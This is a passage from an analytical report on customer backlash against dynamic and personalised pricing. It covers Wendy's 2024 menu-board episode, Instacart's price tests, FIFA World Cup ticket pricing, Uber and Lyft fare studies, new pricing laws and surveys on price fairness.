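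On Tuesday the story spread to the Wall Street Journal, CNN and NBC. In *Wendy's is going to implement Uber-style surge pricing for your Baconator*, Rogelberg (2024) wrote in Fortune that "items will cost more during busier times". Late that day Wendy's reversed course, saying that some reporters had "misconstrued" its plans and that it "would not raise prices when our customers are visiting us most". It said the boards could instead help it to "offer discounts and value offers to our customers more easily", particularly at slow times of day.

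On Wednesday morning, after the statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Wendy's of planning to charge more for lunch "even if the cost to Wendy's stays exactly the same", and called this "price gouging plain and simple". *Wendy's says 'dynamic pricing' is different from 'surge pricing'* (Estrada, 2024) quotes her post and the company's reply that it had never used the term "surge pricing" and did not intend to charge more at peak times.

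Rivals took advantage of the backlash. Burger King gave away Whoppers and posted, "We don't believe in charging people more when they're hungry." Chili's opened a mock support group online, and KFC told the Today show that it had no plans for dynamic pricing. People on social media called for a boycott. Wendy's offered free Cinnabon pastries on 29 February and then a month of $1 burgers.

### What the companies planned and what reporters wrote

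Coca-Cola had little reason to say that people had misunderstood it. Its chairman, Ivester, had described a machine that charged more when people were thirstier, called the higher price fair, and mentioned a trial. Reporters repeated this fairly accurately. Baskin's later assurance that the technology was "not about raising the price" contradicted Ivester, unless the company had changed its mind. Rogelberg's 2024 article was less accurate than the early reporting. It describes the machine as a product that Coca-Cola introduced and that failed because customers resented the price changes, but no customers faced those changes, except possibly in a trial in Japan.

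With Wendy's, both sides stretched the facts. Tanner spoke of testing dynamic pricing but never said whether prices would rise or fall. Reporters who wrote that burgers would cost more at busy times were guessing, although dynamic pricing often works that way. They also tended to leave out how small the first step was. The $20 million paid for boards in company-run restaurants, which made up about 6% of the chain, and franchisees would decide later whether to buy their own.

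However, the company's correction was also misleading. Its denial of the term "surge pricing" was accurate but irrelevant. Tanner had said "dynamic pricing", which a spokesperson had confirmed only the day before, and the correction left that phrase out. Wendy's said it had told investors that the boards would give it "more flexibility to change the display of featured items", but those words are not in the transcript of the call.

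It is not known whether Wendy's ever meant to charge more at lunchtime. Tanner listed the boards among investments that would raise sales and restaurant profit margins, which is equally consistent with higher peak prices and with better upselling. On Monday the spokesperson had already talked about motivating customers to visit and giving them great value, so the company did not invent the discount explanation on Tuesday. A marketing professor writing in The Conversation doubted that Wendy's had never intended an increase.

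### The five questions applied to both plans

The survey-based questions from the previous section give different answers for the two versions of the Wendy's plan.

| Question | Coca-Cola, as Ivester described it | Wendy's, as reporters described it | Wendy's, as the company restated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the reference price? | The machine's usual price, about 75 cents | The usual menu price | The usual menu price |
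| Did the item's costs rise? | No | No | No |
| Who gains from the change? | Coca-Cola and its bottlers | Wendy's and its franchisees | Customers who come at quiet times |
| Does it exploit a shortage or dependence? | Yes, thirst on a hot day | Partly: many people cannot move their lunch hour | No |
| Can customers read the higher price as a withdrawn discount? | No | No | Yes, if the menu price stays where it was |

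The answers about cost and gain predicted most of the backlash. A can of Coke costs about the same to supply in July as in March, and Ivester's only justification for a higher price was that buyers wanted the drink more. Okun thought no firm could announce that strong demand let it charge more, and Ivester came close to doing so.

Critics of Wendy's applied the same principle, dual entitlement, to prices at different times of day, though they didn't name it. Warren objected that the price would rise while the cost stayed the same. Senator Bob Casey of Pennsylvania made the same argument about a milkshake-like dessert in his letter to Tanner of 28 February. Casey (2024) wrote that "a Frosty costs Wendy's the same regardless of the time it is ordered", and concluded that customers should pay the same too.

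The two cases differ a little in how much customers depend on the seller. Someone at a hot stadium may have no other source of a cold drink, whereas a Wendy's customer can often walk to another burger restaurant. But Casey argued that many people, such as students leaving class and workers finishing a shift, cannot choose when they eat. He also worried that the price might change while a driver was stuck in the drive-through lane and unable to go elsewhere.

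Only the restated plan passes, and only on a condition. Suppose a burger costs $6 all day. Wendy's could do any of the following:

| Plan | Busy hours | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price at busy times | $7 | $6 |
| Raise the menu price, then discount at quiet times | $7 | $6 |
| Keep the menu price and discount at quiet times | $6 | $5 |

The first two plans charge identical prices. A customer used to paying $6 at lunch pays a dollar more under both, and someone who remembers the old menu will notice. Casey asked Tanner how the public could know that Wendy's would not choose the second plan, with what he called misleading "discounts" from a new high price. The company's promise not to raise prices at its busiest times rules out the first plan. It would also rule out the second if Wendy's meant it to cover menu prices, but the statement was not that specific. A chain that raises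 its menu prices every year for inflation could hardly promise never to raise them.

The five questions rest on surveys from the 1980s, so nobody fitted them to these episodes. Still, two famous failures are a poor test of the questions' predictions, because they leave out plans that fail the questions but draw no protest. Los Angeles Times' *Wendy's gulps back surge pricing idea as complaints expose limited tolerance* describes one such plan. Rachel's Kitchen, a small Las Vegas chain, varied its prices on delivery apps, so a $12 sandwich might cost $12.60 at peak hours and $11.05 after lunch. Its restaurants kept fixed prices, and the article mentions no protest. The peak increase was only 5%, and people ordering through an app may be used to paying more there.

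In the same article, Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData said travellers tolerate changing fares and room rates because the supply of seats and rooms is fixed, while a burger that costs $5 one minute and $6 the next would simply annoy people. Fixed supply cannot be the whole explanation, because hardware stores run out of snow shovels too. Habit must also matter, since air passengers have had decades to learn that fares change, while burger buyers are used to a price that stays the same all day.

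### What the companies could have known beforehand

The snow shovel survey was published in 1986, so Coca-Cola could have read it by 1999. Charging more for a Coke in a heatwave is nearly the same as charging more for a shovel after a snowstorm. Less money is involved and a thirsty person is harmed less, but respondents had also objected to a higher price for scarce apples, when there was no emergency.

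Wendy's had more warning than Coca-Cola. It had Coca-Cola's experience to learn from, and the old surveys had covered a restaurant's surcharge for Saturday nights. In 2023 Capterra, a website that compares business software, asked 900 American restaurant customers about dynamic pricing. Over half said it was the same as price gouging, and 65% said it would make choosing a restaurant harder, as Rogelberg reports. In an interview in August, the head of Lyft had said that riders hated surge pricing "with a fiery passion".

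Wendy's could not have predicted the strength of the reaction from this evidence. The Capterra figures measure what people say about a phrase, and many of the same people still use Uber. But the figures were enough for Wendy's to foresee that about half its customers would take "dynamic pricing" to mean higher prices unless the company immediately explained the term.

Estrada noted that people were already complaining about ordinary fast-food prices in early 2024, with some Big Mac meals at $18. On the earnings call, finance chief Gunther Plosch told analysts that consumers were "under pressure" and that people from households earning less than $75,000 were coming in less often. He also expected ingredient costs to stay flat in 2024. Both remarks were in the same transcript as the pricing plan, so critics could have cited them to argue that Wendy's had no excuse for it.

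Wendy's also had an early warning in the trade press headline of 15 February, but it did not use the next eleven days to explain that it meant discounts at quiet times. When reporters then called, the spokesperson repeated the phrase that had caused the alarm.

### Whether an announcement to investors caused the damage

The professor in The Conversation blames the timing. Wendy's told investors about a test that would not start until 2025, many months before customers needed to hear about it, and he assumes it did so to lift the share price. If so, it had little success. Analysts ignored the remark, and after disappointing results the shares fell on 21 February to their lowest price in a year. The shares barely moved when the outcry came the following week.

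Investors like to hear that revenue will grow while costs stay the same, but consumers tend to think it unfair to raise prices when costs haven't risen. An executive who pitches a price increase to shareholders will therefore tend to describe it in the terms most likely to offend customers, who can read the remarks in a public transcript.

But the audience cannot be the main cause, because Ivester gave his interview to a general news magazine and got much the same response. The trade press carried Tanner's exact words for eleven days without harm to Wendy's, and anger broke out when general news outlets recast them as "Uber-style surge pricing". If Wendy's had stayed silent until 2025, it would have postponed the problem until a customer photographed two menu boards with different prices, and by then it might have built and tested the whole system.

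Seen that way, the early announcement may have been a mistake that did little harm. The professor, a self-confessed cynic, wonders whether Wendy's was testing how people would respond, and notes research showing that firms sometimes announce price increases and withdraw them if the reaction is bad. There is no evidence that Wendy's did this on purpose, and its press office's confused replies suggest that it didn't.

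### What Wendy's has done since

There appears to be no public record of Wendy's testing prices that rise at busy hours. It kept the menu boards, and in an early 2026 earnings call reproduced by Stock Alarm, management credited them and an AI ordering system with better upselling and productivity. Tanner had mentioned these less controversial uses alongside dynamic pricing.

Wendy's has also talked about prices more cautiously. "I don't think we're going to get too greedy," Plosch said in May 2024, and Quartz reported that the company was using an outside consultant to check its pricing decisions. Executives had already told investors about a pricing consultant in 2022.

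Wendy's recent offers have simple prices that customers can know before they arrive, unlike prices that change by the hour. In January 2026 it introduced a permanent value menu at $4, $6 and $8 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October it added a burger, fries and drink for $7.99 for a limited time (*Fresh Beef, Fresh Deal*, 2026). Wendy's may have introduced these offers more because customers were short of money than because of the events of 2024.

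Wendy's now faces a different accusation about pricing technology. Claims Journal's *Wendy's Hit With US Class Action Over Menu Pricing* (2026) describes a suit that a customer filed in Maryland in November against Wendy's and NCR Voyix, which supplies its sales software. He alleges that they used shared sales data to coordinate prices among restaurants that ought to compete. Two more customers sued in Ohio on 1 December. *New class action says Wendy's helped its restaurants coordinate prices* (Richards, 2026) reports their claim that a consultant used pooled data to recommend which items to reprice, by how much and where. They also allege that some franchise contracts require owners to follow the recommended prices. No court has ruled on either suit. The legal question in both is whether competitors agreed on prices, not whether Wendy's used surge pricing, so a price increase could be illegal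 even if every customer thought it fair.

### Looking for lost sales

Coca-Cola never put its variable-price vending machine into general use, and contemporary reports contain no evidence that people bought less Coke because of the story.

The figures for Wendy's are hard to interpret. Sales at its established American restaurants grew by 0.6% in the first quarter of 2024, down from 0.9% the quarter before. The chain had fewer customers than a year earlier, although Insider Monkey's *The Wendy's Company (NASDAQ:WEN) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) records Tanner telling investors that the trend improved in each month of the quarter. March, the first full month after the outcry, was the best of the three by that measure. Tanner also said that Wendy's had kept its share of the burger market and that monthly users of its app had risen by over 40% since the previous quarter. A serious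 boycott should have shown up in at least one of those numbers.

A small loss of sales might not have shown up in the quarterly figures. The outcry began five weeks before the end of a thirteen-week quarter. If it had cost Wendy's 2% of its American sales in those weeks, the total for the quarter would have dropped by only about 0.8%, too little to distinguish from the effects of the weather and the $1 burgers. On 15 February Plosch predicted that worldwide growth in the first quarter would be slightly below the 3% to 4% he expected for the year, and it came in at 0.9%. That shortfall leaves room for a small loss from the outcry, but since Wendy's held its share of the market, its competitors must have had a slow quarter too.

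The company's serious troubles came later. Worldwide sales at established restaurants fell 2.1% in early 2025, according to AllMind's *WEN Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. *Wendy's closes hundreds of restaurants after plunge in same-store sales* (Durbin, 2026) reported several hundred American closures the following February. By the third quarter of 2026, American sales at established restaurants were falling by 5.7% a year, and a new chief executive was attempting a turnaround (24/7 Wall St., *Wendy's Q3 2026*, 2026).

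Okun thought that customers react slowly to a price increase, so a delay alone does not rule out the 2024 episode as a cause of Wendy's later struggles. But his customers leave because they discover that they are paying more, and Wendy's had no surge price for them to discover. Associated Press' *Wendy's, struggling with beef prices and growing competition, gets a buyout offer* (2026) gives two more ordinary explanations in its title. Burger King, which mocked Wendy's in 2024, has since overtaken it to become the second-largest American burger chain, but its parent company credits years of work on restaurants and menus, according to Morningstar's *Burger King's Turnaround Attracts Price-Conscious Diners as 3Q Sales Rise* (2026).

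The restaurants that Wendy's runs itself, which were due to get the boards first, have also outperformed the American chain as a whole. Their sales growth was 3.1 percentage points higher, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call on the 2025 results. Management attributed this to better service. The lead proves little about pricing, but one would expect these restaurants to have done worse if customers had been avoiding the new boards.

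## Instacart, the World Cup and ride-hailing: backlash against prices in use

Coca-Cola and Wendy's angered people with prices that nobody had paid. The grocery app Instacart, football's governing body FIFA and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft drew complaints about prices that customers already saw when they went to buy. Instacart drew complaints even though demand had not changed.

### Instacart's price tests

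Instacart lets people order groceries from local shops for delivery or collection. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price tests, and from 2023 it offered these tests to retailers, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The software randomly assigned customers to groups, some of which saw a price slightly above the usual one and others a price slightly below it. Sales in each group gave retailers the demand estimates that a pricing optimiser needs.

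Instacart advertised that the software could increase a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%. It told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the effect on any one shopper was "negligible".

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how three organisations exposed the tests. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation. In September 2025 they asked volunteers to join video calls, select the same store on Instacart and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. Another group did this in a conference room in Washington. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. In all, 437 people sent in prices, but many of their files were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the results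 rest on 193 of them.

The volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. A Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals varied less, by about 7%, because a shopper with a high price for one item often had a low price for another.

The researchers applied that 7% to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates a household of four spends on groceries in a year, and warned of a cost of about $1,200. Instacart called the figure "completely wrong", with some justification. At the five stores, the most expensive basket cost between 4% and 8% more than the cheapest, so the 7% is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest totals. A family would pay $1,200 more only if it always got the highest prices and was compared with a family that always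 got the lowest. Random assignment makes that unlikely, unless the software kept the same people in the same groups.

Instacart's main defence was that the tests were random and used no personal or demographic data. The volunteers' results are consistent with this. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of the app, and found no meaningful differences, though a sample of 193 people spread over five stores could miss a small effect.

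Instacart's claim that retailers controlled their own prices was a weaker defence, because Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. The app copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs, and it was testing how large that charge should be. Two of the five stores in the study were Targets, so Instacart itself was responsible for the experiment at those stores.

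Some volunteers also saw different "original" prices beside the same selling price. At one Safeway, a bottle of ketchup was $4.99 for everyone, but the crossed-out price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, which gave shoppers different reference prices for the same deal.

The findings came out on 9 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On 17 December, Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. Instacart first published a rebuttal of what it called myths, but on 22 December it ended all tests of item prices and admitted that it "fell short" of expectations for some customers. It continued to test promotions and discounts, and retailers could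 still charge different prices at different stores.

Instacart said it ended its pricing experiments because of customer feedback. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) also credits the threat of government action and notes that the company's share price had dropped. All of this happened within 13 days, so outsiders can't tell how much customers' anger alone would have achieved.

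### Why random prices offended people

The survey findings about demand shocks and costs do not predict this backlash. Instacart's tests were not a response to a shortage or to a customer's lack of alternatives. If as many shoppers paid less as paid more, the retailer may not have earned a higher profit per item during the test. The closest case in the 1980s surveys is the grocery chain that charged more in one town, but that chain was exploiting a lack of competition there.

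Instacart's critics compared a price with what somebody else was paying at the same moment, whereas under dual entitlement people compare it with an earlier or usual price. Customers objected to charging people different prices before they had heard of the tests. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that the researchers surveyed 2,240 American adults in September 2025, and that 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge users different prices for any reason. Opposition to particular practices is probably lower, since "any reason" includes discounts for pensioners, which few people mind.

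The tests also looked worse when prices were compared with the lowest one. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, while 22% saw $4.69, 8% saw $4.31 and 8% saw $3.99. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price. If the standard price was $4.89, no volunteer saw a higher price than that, and those who saw $3.99 were offered 18% off. Groundwork Collaborative instead described the highest price as 23% above the lowest. Both calculations are correct, but the press repeated the 23% figure.

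A seller testing prices can avoid this comparison by varying them between stores or weeks, so that people who shop together see the same price. The vending machine experiment described earlier varied prices between machines. Such tests need more data because stores and weeks also differ in other ways. Customers may still object to the price itself.

### World Cup tickets

For the 2026 men's World Cup in the United States, Canada and Mexico, FIFA let ticket prices move with demand for the first time. It called its method "variable pricing", meaning that it might change prices between and during sales phases after reviewing demand and availability for each match. FIFA denied using dynamic pricing because "prices will not be automatically modified", a distinction that few others accepted.

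Reporters mostly called FIFA's pricing dynamic anyway, and *FIFA's foray into dynamic pricing may be backfiring* (Rogelberg, 2026) described an automated system. Whether the system was automated matters to anyone auditing the software, but fans had little reason to care. Survey respondents objected to the more expensive snow shovels even though no software was mentioned.

The Athletic, a sports news outlet, calculated that prices in FIFA's three main ticket categories rose by 34% on average between October 2025 and April 2026. The most expensive ordinary ticket for the 2022 final cost $1,607, while prices for the 2026 final passed $13,000. Even Donald Trump said of the cost of a ticket, "I wouldn't pay it either, to be honest."

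Resale prices then fell for several matches. The figures below come from ABC News' *Still thinking about World Cup tickets?* (2026), AsiaOne's *World Cup quarterfinal resale prices drop* (2026) and 6abc's *FIFA World Cup final ticket prices average $11,000 as demand surges* (2026).

| Match | Date | Seller | Cheapest listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v Paraguay | 10 June | FIFA, new tickets | $1,120 |
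| United States v Paraguay | 10 June | FIFA's resale site | $661 |
| Spain v Belgium, quarter-final | Before the United States went out | TickPick, resale | $3,261 |
| Spain v Belgium, quarter-final | 10 July | TickPick, resale | $1,381 |
| Final | 10 June | SeatGeek, resale | $7,986 |
| Final | 16 July | Several resale sites | About $5,000 |

FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, defended the prices as normal for the American market. Resale prices and unsold seats are evidence against this. The day before the tournament began, fans were reselling tickets for the American team's opening match at 41% less than the cheapest ticket FIFA itself was selling. Nine days before the final, FIFA still had nearly 1,200 seats on sale at $7,380.

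On the eve of the tournament, 75 of the 104 matches had seats left, including both semi-finals. FIFA was also holding back tickets for fans of teams that had yet to qualify for later rounds, and it said some tickets are always on sale. An unsold seat in June therefore does not prove the price was too high. Many of the remaining seats were in expensive categories that FIFA had added in April, but more than 370 seats at $180 were also available for Egypt against Iran, so some matches were less popular.

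In December 2025, after protests around the world, FIFA cut the price of some tickets for teams' most loyal fans to $60, even for the final, according to CBS News' *FIFA slashes price of some World Cup tickets*. Four months later, it raised prices again for everyone else. New York's mayor separately obtained 1,000 tickets at $50 each for city residents.

FIFA also argued that high prices keep money away from scalpers, people who buy tickets only to resell them. Euronews' *Do the World Cup's pricey tickets reflect US market rates* (2026) reports that experts and consumer groups disputed FIFA's comparison with American sport. FIFA had its own interest in resale because it took 15% from the buyer and another 15% from the seller on its official resale site.

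FIFA describes itself as a not-for-profit organisation that returns 90% of its revenue to football. This seems to have won it little sympathy, even though far fewer survey respondents had objected to the doll auction when the proceeds went to UNICEF. Perhaps fans don't regard FIFA as a charity, or perhaps they thought a donation should be the buyer's choice.

In May 2026 the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey announced an investigation into FIFA's World Cup ticket sales, citing reports that FIFA had staggered the sales to inflate demand and misled fans about where they would sit. Both allegations concern deception, which the law covers, rather than high prices alone.

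The tournament still drew more than 6.6 million spectators, and FIFA projected revenue above €7 billion, according to Pakistan Today's *2026 World Cup breaks attendance and TV records* (2026). Singh (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup had its flaws*, judged the tournament a success for FIFA on most measures. The attendance record owes a lot to the larger 48-team format, as Geo News' *With more matches, World Cup shatters attendance and TV records* (2026) points out, and the record does not show how many fans the prices kept away.

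FIFA is the only seller of World Cup matches, so angry fans could not go to a competitor. Victor Matheson, an economist at the College of the Holy Cross, told Rogelberg that the damage might come later, if children whose parents cannot afford tickets never become fans. This would be the delayed reaction Okun described, but over a generation, and it would be very hard to measure.

### Different fares for the same ride

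In March and April 2026 Consumer Reports tested whether Uber and Lyft charge different people different fares for the same journey. Its 174 volunteers looked up more than 40 routes at prearranged times. For 30 of the routes they checked prices without buying rides, usually within a few minutes of each other and often within the same minute. In Portland, Oregon, some volunteers also bought rides.

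Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found at least two groups of prices on all 30 routes it covered. On the median route, the highest group was about 50% above the lowest. In Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different fares for the same Lyft trip.

Discounts explain much of the variation in fares. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Their fares ranged from about $55 to $60 before discounts, a gap of 9%, and from $41.21 to $56.96 after discounts, a gap of 38%. Both companies admit that they use personal data to decide who gets discounts and promotions, but deny using it to set the basic fare. Discounts can't explain all of the variation, however, because two people with no discount saw fares of $65.95 and $94.96 on one Florida route.

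Consumer Reports concluded that nearly 11% of the advertised discounts were fake. On the same Florida route, Uber offered one woman a ride at $65.95 beside a crossed-out price of $82.08, while 40 other riders saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Uber replied that a crossed-out price with a label such as "Fares lower than usual" compares the fare with past ones and does not offer a discount, but few riders are likely to read it that way. A customer who rarely takes the same trip twice may have no reference price other than the crossed-out one.

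The companies disputed the method. Uber argued that two requests made a few seconds apart are different trips because drivers and demand change in between. Lyft said that dozens of people checking one route at once could have raised the price. It also presented demand-based price differences as an advantage of its service, according to FOX LA's *Same rides, different prices* (2026).

Some of this is plausible. Consumer Reports acknowledges that it could not see the supply of drivers, the estimated waiting time or delays in the phone network. But many volunteers saw fares within a few cents of each other, which is hard to explain if every request is unique. Keith Chen, an economist who helped to create Uber's surge pricing, thinks the data reveal a baseline price. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies for San Francisco, doubts that a few dozen people could have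 moved fares so much in large cities. The study shows that fares differ more than riders would expect, but it does not establish the cause.

Consumer Reports president Phil Radford (2026) said that "people expect prices to change when demand spikes" but do not expect two customers to pay very different amounts for the same ride at the same time. He was speaking for a campaign, and customers still complain about surge pricing, but Uber riders have had years to get used to higher prices at busy times. Instacart faced the same complaint about customers being charged different amounts.

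Other riders were most concerned about their dependence on the apps. Gretchen Forsyth, a 75-year-old in Nevada who is legally blind, relies on them for shopping and doctors' appointments. When Consumer Reports told her what it had found, she said, "They're taking advantage of my situation." The study contains no evidence that either company charged her more because of her disability, and Uber denies using disability to set prices or promotions. Lyft has patented a way of scoring a rider's willingness to pay, but the patent doesn't show that Lyft uses the method.

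Airline passengers have the same fear. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including JetBlue, Delta, United, Uber, Lyft and Instacart, to explain how they set prices. The agency wants to know whether people pay different prices because of their personal data. An airline could raise a customer's fare if her searches showed that she had to reach a sick relative by Friday, much as the landlord in the survey raised the rent after learning about his tenant's new job. The FTC has not accused any of the companies of doing this, and James stresses that the orders only request information.

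### The three cases compared

| Case | What set off the anger | How people found out | Did the seller retreat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Different prices for the same item in the same store at the same time | Volunteers compared screenshots | Yes, after 13 days, but it kept testing discounts |
| FIFA | Very high prices that rose with demand | FIFA published the prices | Partly: some $60 tickets, then further increases |
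| Uber and Lyft | Different fares for the same route, and doubtful discounts | Volunteers compared fares | No: both defended their pricing |

FIFA openly broke the rule against raising prices when demand surges, and made only minor concessions. Instacart broke a rule that the 1986 surveys barely covered, and stopped almost at once. The size of the price increase does not seem to have decided how far each one retreated. Instacart had more to lose than FIFA, because grocery shoppers buy every week and can easily go back to the supermarket, and its tests brought in only a small gain. Uber and Lyft also have repeat customers, but together they hold about 95% of the American ride-hailing market and both faced the accusation at the same time, so a rider who switched from one to the other would not escape the practice.

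### Why these cases cannot give the rate of backlash

These cases cannot show that customers nearly always punish a price that breaks the norm, because they became known only through the outrage or the investigations that led to it, and unfair prices that customers never notice go unreported.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 sellers each charge a price that most people would call unfair. Customers find out about 20 of them, and 15 of those provoke an outcry. Someone who follows the news sees only the 15 outcries. Yet the backlash hit just 1.5% of all the sellers, compared with 75% of those who were found out. The news would look the same if there were 100,000 sellers and customers still found out about only those 20.

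The rate of backlash is the product of two other rates:

share of unfair prices that cause a backlash = share that customers discover × share of discovered prices that cause a backlash

A collection of famous cases doesn't provide either of the numbers on the right. The Instacart case shows how much the first one matters. Retailers had been able to run Instacart's price tests since 2023, but the public reacted only when somebody compared the screenshots. A manager could have concluded from complaints in the summer of 2025 that shoppers did not mind the tests.

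Investigators also choose whom to investigate. Groundwork Collaborative picked Instacart because it dominates online grocery shopping in the United States. A small regional chain running identical tests would more likely have gone unnoticed, so large companies are probably over-represented among the known cases. Algorithmic pricing is probably over-represented too. Every seller in the table changes prices with algorithms or was accused of doing so, partly because journalists in 2025 and 2026 were looking for such cases.

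Looking only at public scandals can also hide harm to sellers, because some customers who dislike a price buy elsewhere without complaining. A seller with no scandal may have lost many of them.

To estimate how often price changes provoke backlash, researchers would need a list of changes compiled without regard to what happened afterwards. Dinerstein and colleagues had such a list in their data on store prices during storms, but they did not track how customers reacted to each change. Individual cases are more useful for disproving general claims. The Instacart case, for example, refutes the claim that customers will accept different prices as long as nobody uses their personal data.

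### From norm to law

When the FTC opened an earlier inquiry in 2024, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that even if the practice was legal, "consumers may well see personalized pricing as unfair or even manipulative" (quoted in FKKS's *FTC Announces Inquiry Into Surveillance Pricing*). He was describing an unwritten norm, parts of which had appeared in legislation by late 2026.

New York State acted first, with a law in force since November 2025 that requires companies to disclose clearly when they use a customer's personal data to set a price. In January 2026 the state's attorney general complained that Instacart had put its notice on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print. The bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey, Seattle and New York City followed in 2026.

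Federal action has been slower. On the day the Instacart findings appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego announced the One Fair Price Act, which would stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices. The bill went to a Senate committee. In August 2026 the FTC proposed to treat personalised pricing as potentially deceptive or unfair if the seller doesn't clearly disclose the practice, its basis and the data used, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) notes that the agency conceded Congress had not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

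New York's disclosure law and a bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in July 2025 both came before the Instacart findings, so the scandals did not start this movement. But the findings gave legislators a concrete example, which a Pennsylvania state senator cited when he announced his own bill. Public dislike of a practice doesn't guarantee a law. In 2025 the sponsors of a ban in Colorado withdrew it after businesses objected, and California's legislators narrowed theirs to grocery stores and then postponed it.

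Most of these measures cover only prices based on personal data. A random price test like Instacart's uses no personal data, so the One Fair Price Act would not forbid the practice that was in the news when Gallego announced it. FIFA's prices were the same for everyone who looked at the same time, so a ban on personalised pricing would not cover them. Sellers who check only whether a price is legal would have approved both practices.

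## Surveying customers before a price changes

A seller that wants to know whether customers will call a price unfair can ask some of them before charging it. The surveys published in 1986 include good questions to use, but their percentages come from two Canadian cities more than forty years ago and cover only a few kinds of product.

### How well the 1986 results carry over

The basic rule held in both Moscow and New York in May 1990, when the state still set most Soviet prices. For *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) telephoned random samples of people in the two cities and asked them identical questions. The Soviet respondents felt less warmly towards business, but attitudes to fairness were basically similar. Eyster and colleagues, who give the sample sizes as 391 and 361, cite the survey as further evidence that people dislike increases that widen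 the seller's markup.

*Perceptions of price fairness* (Gielissen, Dutilh and Graafland, 2008), a survey of 307 Dutch people, also found that respondents thought price increases fairer when they came from higher costs rather than higher demand. Respondents also thought an increase fairer if it benefited poor people or small organisations rather than rich people or big ones. Customers might therefore accept an increase from a corner shop that they would object to from a supermarket chain.

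Sarah Maxwell's 1995 survey of 72 Florida students is weaker evidence and cannot settle whether hardship matters. She found a gap of 17 points between hardship and ordinary demand, but chance alone could produce a gap of 19 points if half the students judged each case.

The strength of people's objections varies much more than the rule itself. For *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (2024), Snir, Levy and colleagues surveyed 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in November and December 2020. Each person judged price increases of about 30% on five products. For each product, the researchers randomly chose whether to blame higher demand, blame a shortage caused by pandemic lockdowns, or give no reason.

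| | Americans who objected | Israelis who objected |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason given, all products** | | |
| Shortage caused by lockdowns | 46% | 68% |
| Higher demand | 56% | 82% |
| None | 57% | 82% |
| **Product, all reasons** | | |
| Face masks | 52% | 71% |
| Hand sanitiser | 68% | 79% |
| Toilet paper | 68% | Not asked |
| Eggs | Not asked | 83% |
| Chicken | 37% | 76% |
| Dijon mustard | 40% | 78% |

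In both countries, fewer people objected when the increase came from a supply problem, but the difference was only 11 points in the United States and 15 in Israel, compared with 61 points between the snow shovel and lettuce questions in 1986. The difference may be smaller partly because the pandemic question described a shortage rather than an increase in the wholesale price, and under dual entitlement a shortage alone does not justify a higher price.

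Whether Americans objected to a price increase depended more on the product than on the cause of the shortage. Two-thirds objected to more expensive toilet paper even when lockdowns had caused the shortage. People objected slightly more to increases on goods that were important to them, but importance explains little of the difference between products. Americans rated chicken and hand sanitiser almost equally important, yet 37% objected to the increase for chicken and 68% to the increase for sanitiser.

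The comparison between countries is less reliable. Snir and colleagues recruited the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and the Israelis through a business-news site and social media, so some of the difference may come from who answered. The researchers suggest that Israelis, who already consider their country expensive, object to any increase.

Sellers also make changes that the 1986 questions did not cover, such as keeping the price the same while the product gets worse. Friedman and Toubia, in *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, asked 344 people about a yoga studio that kept its usual price. In one version, the studio had moved its classes online, where customers valued them $5 less. In the other, the classes were as good as before, but the studio's costs had fallen by $5 per customer. On a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 9 (completely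 fair), people rated keeping the price 5.95 when the classes were worse and 6.57 when the studio's costs had fallen.

The same researchers asked 825 people about a 5% price increase that paid for pandemic precautions. The average fairness rating was 6.57 for a hotel and 5.80 for an airline. People judged the hotel's increase fairer when it had hired more cleaners than when it had left rooms empty to keep guests apart. For the airline, the reason for the increase made no difference. An explanation that makes a price increase seem fairer in one industry may therefore not do so in another.

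Inflation can also change customers' answers from year to year. Eyster and colleagues describe a survey in which 362 people in New Jersey imagined that all prices and incomes had risen 25% in six months. An armchair that used to cost $400 now cost $500, so it was no harder to afford, but 38% said they would be less likely to buy it.

### Discounts for poorer buyers

Instacart's customers objected to different prices for the same item. *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) reports six experiments, with 3,951 participants, that tested whether people accept such differences when the lower price helps the poor.

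Participants received coins worth a fraction of a cent each and could buy a good from either of two stores. Most had 100 coins and a few had 50. One store charged everyone 100 coins, while the other charged poorer customers 50 and everyone else 100. The richer customers paid the same at either store, so if they didn't care about the discount, about half should have bought from each.

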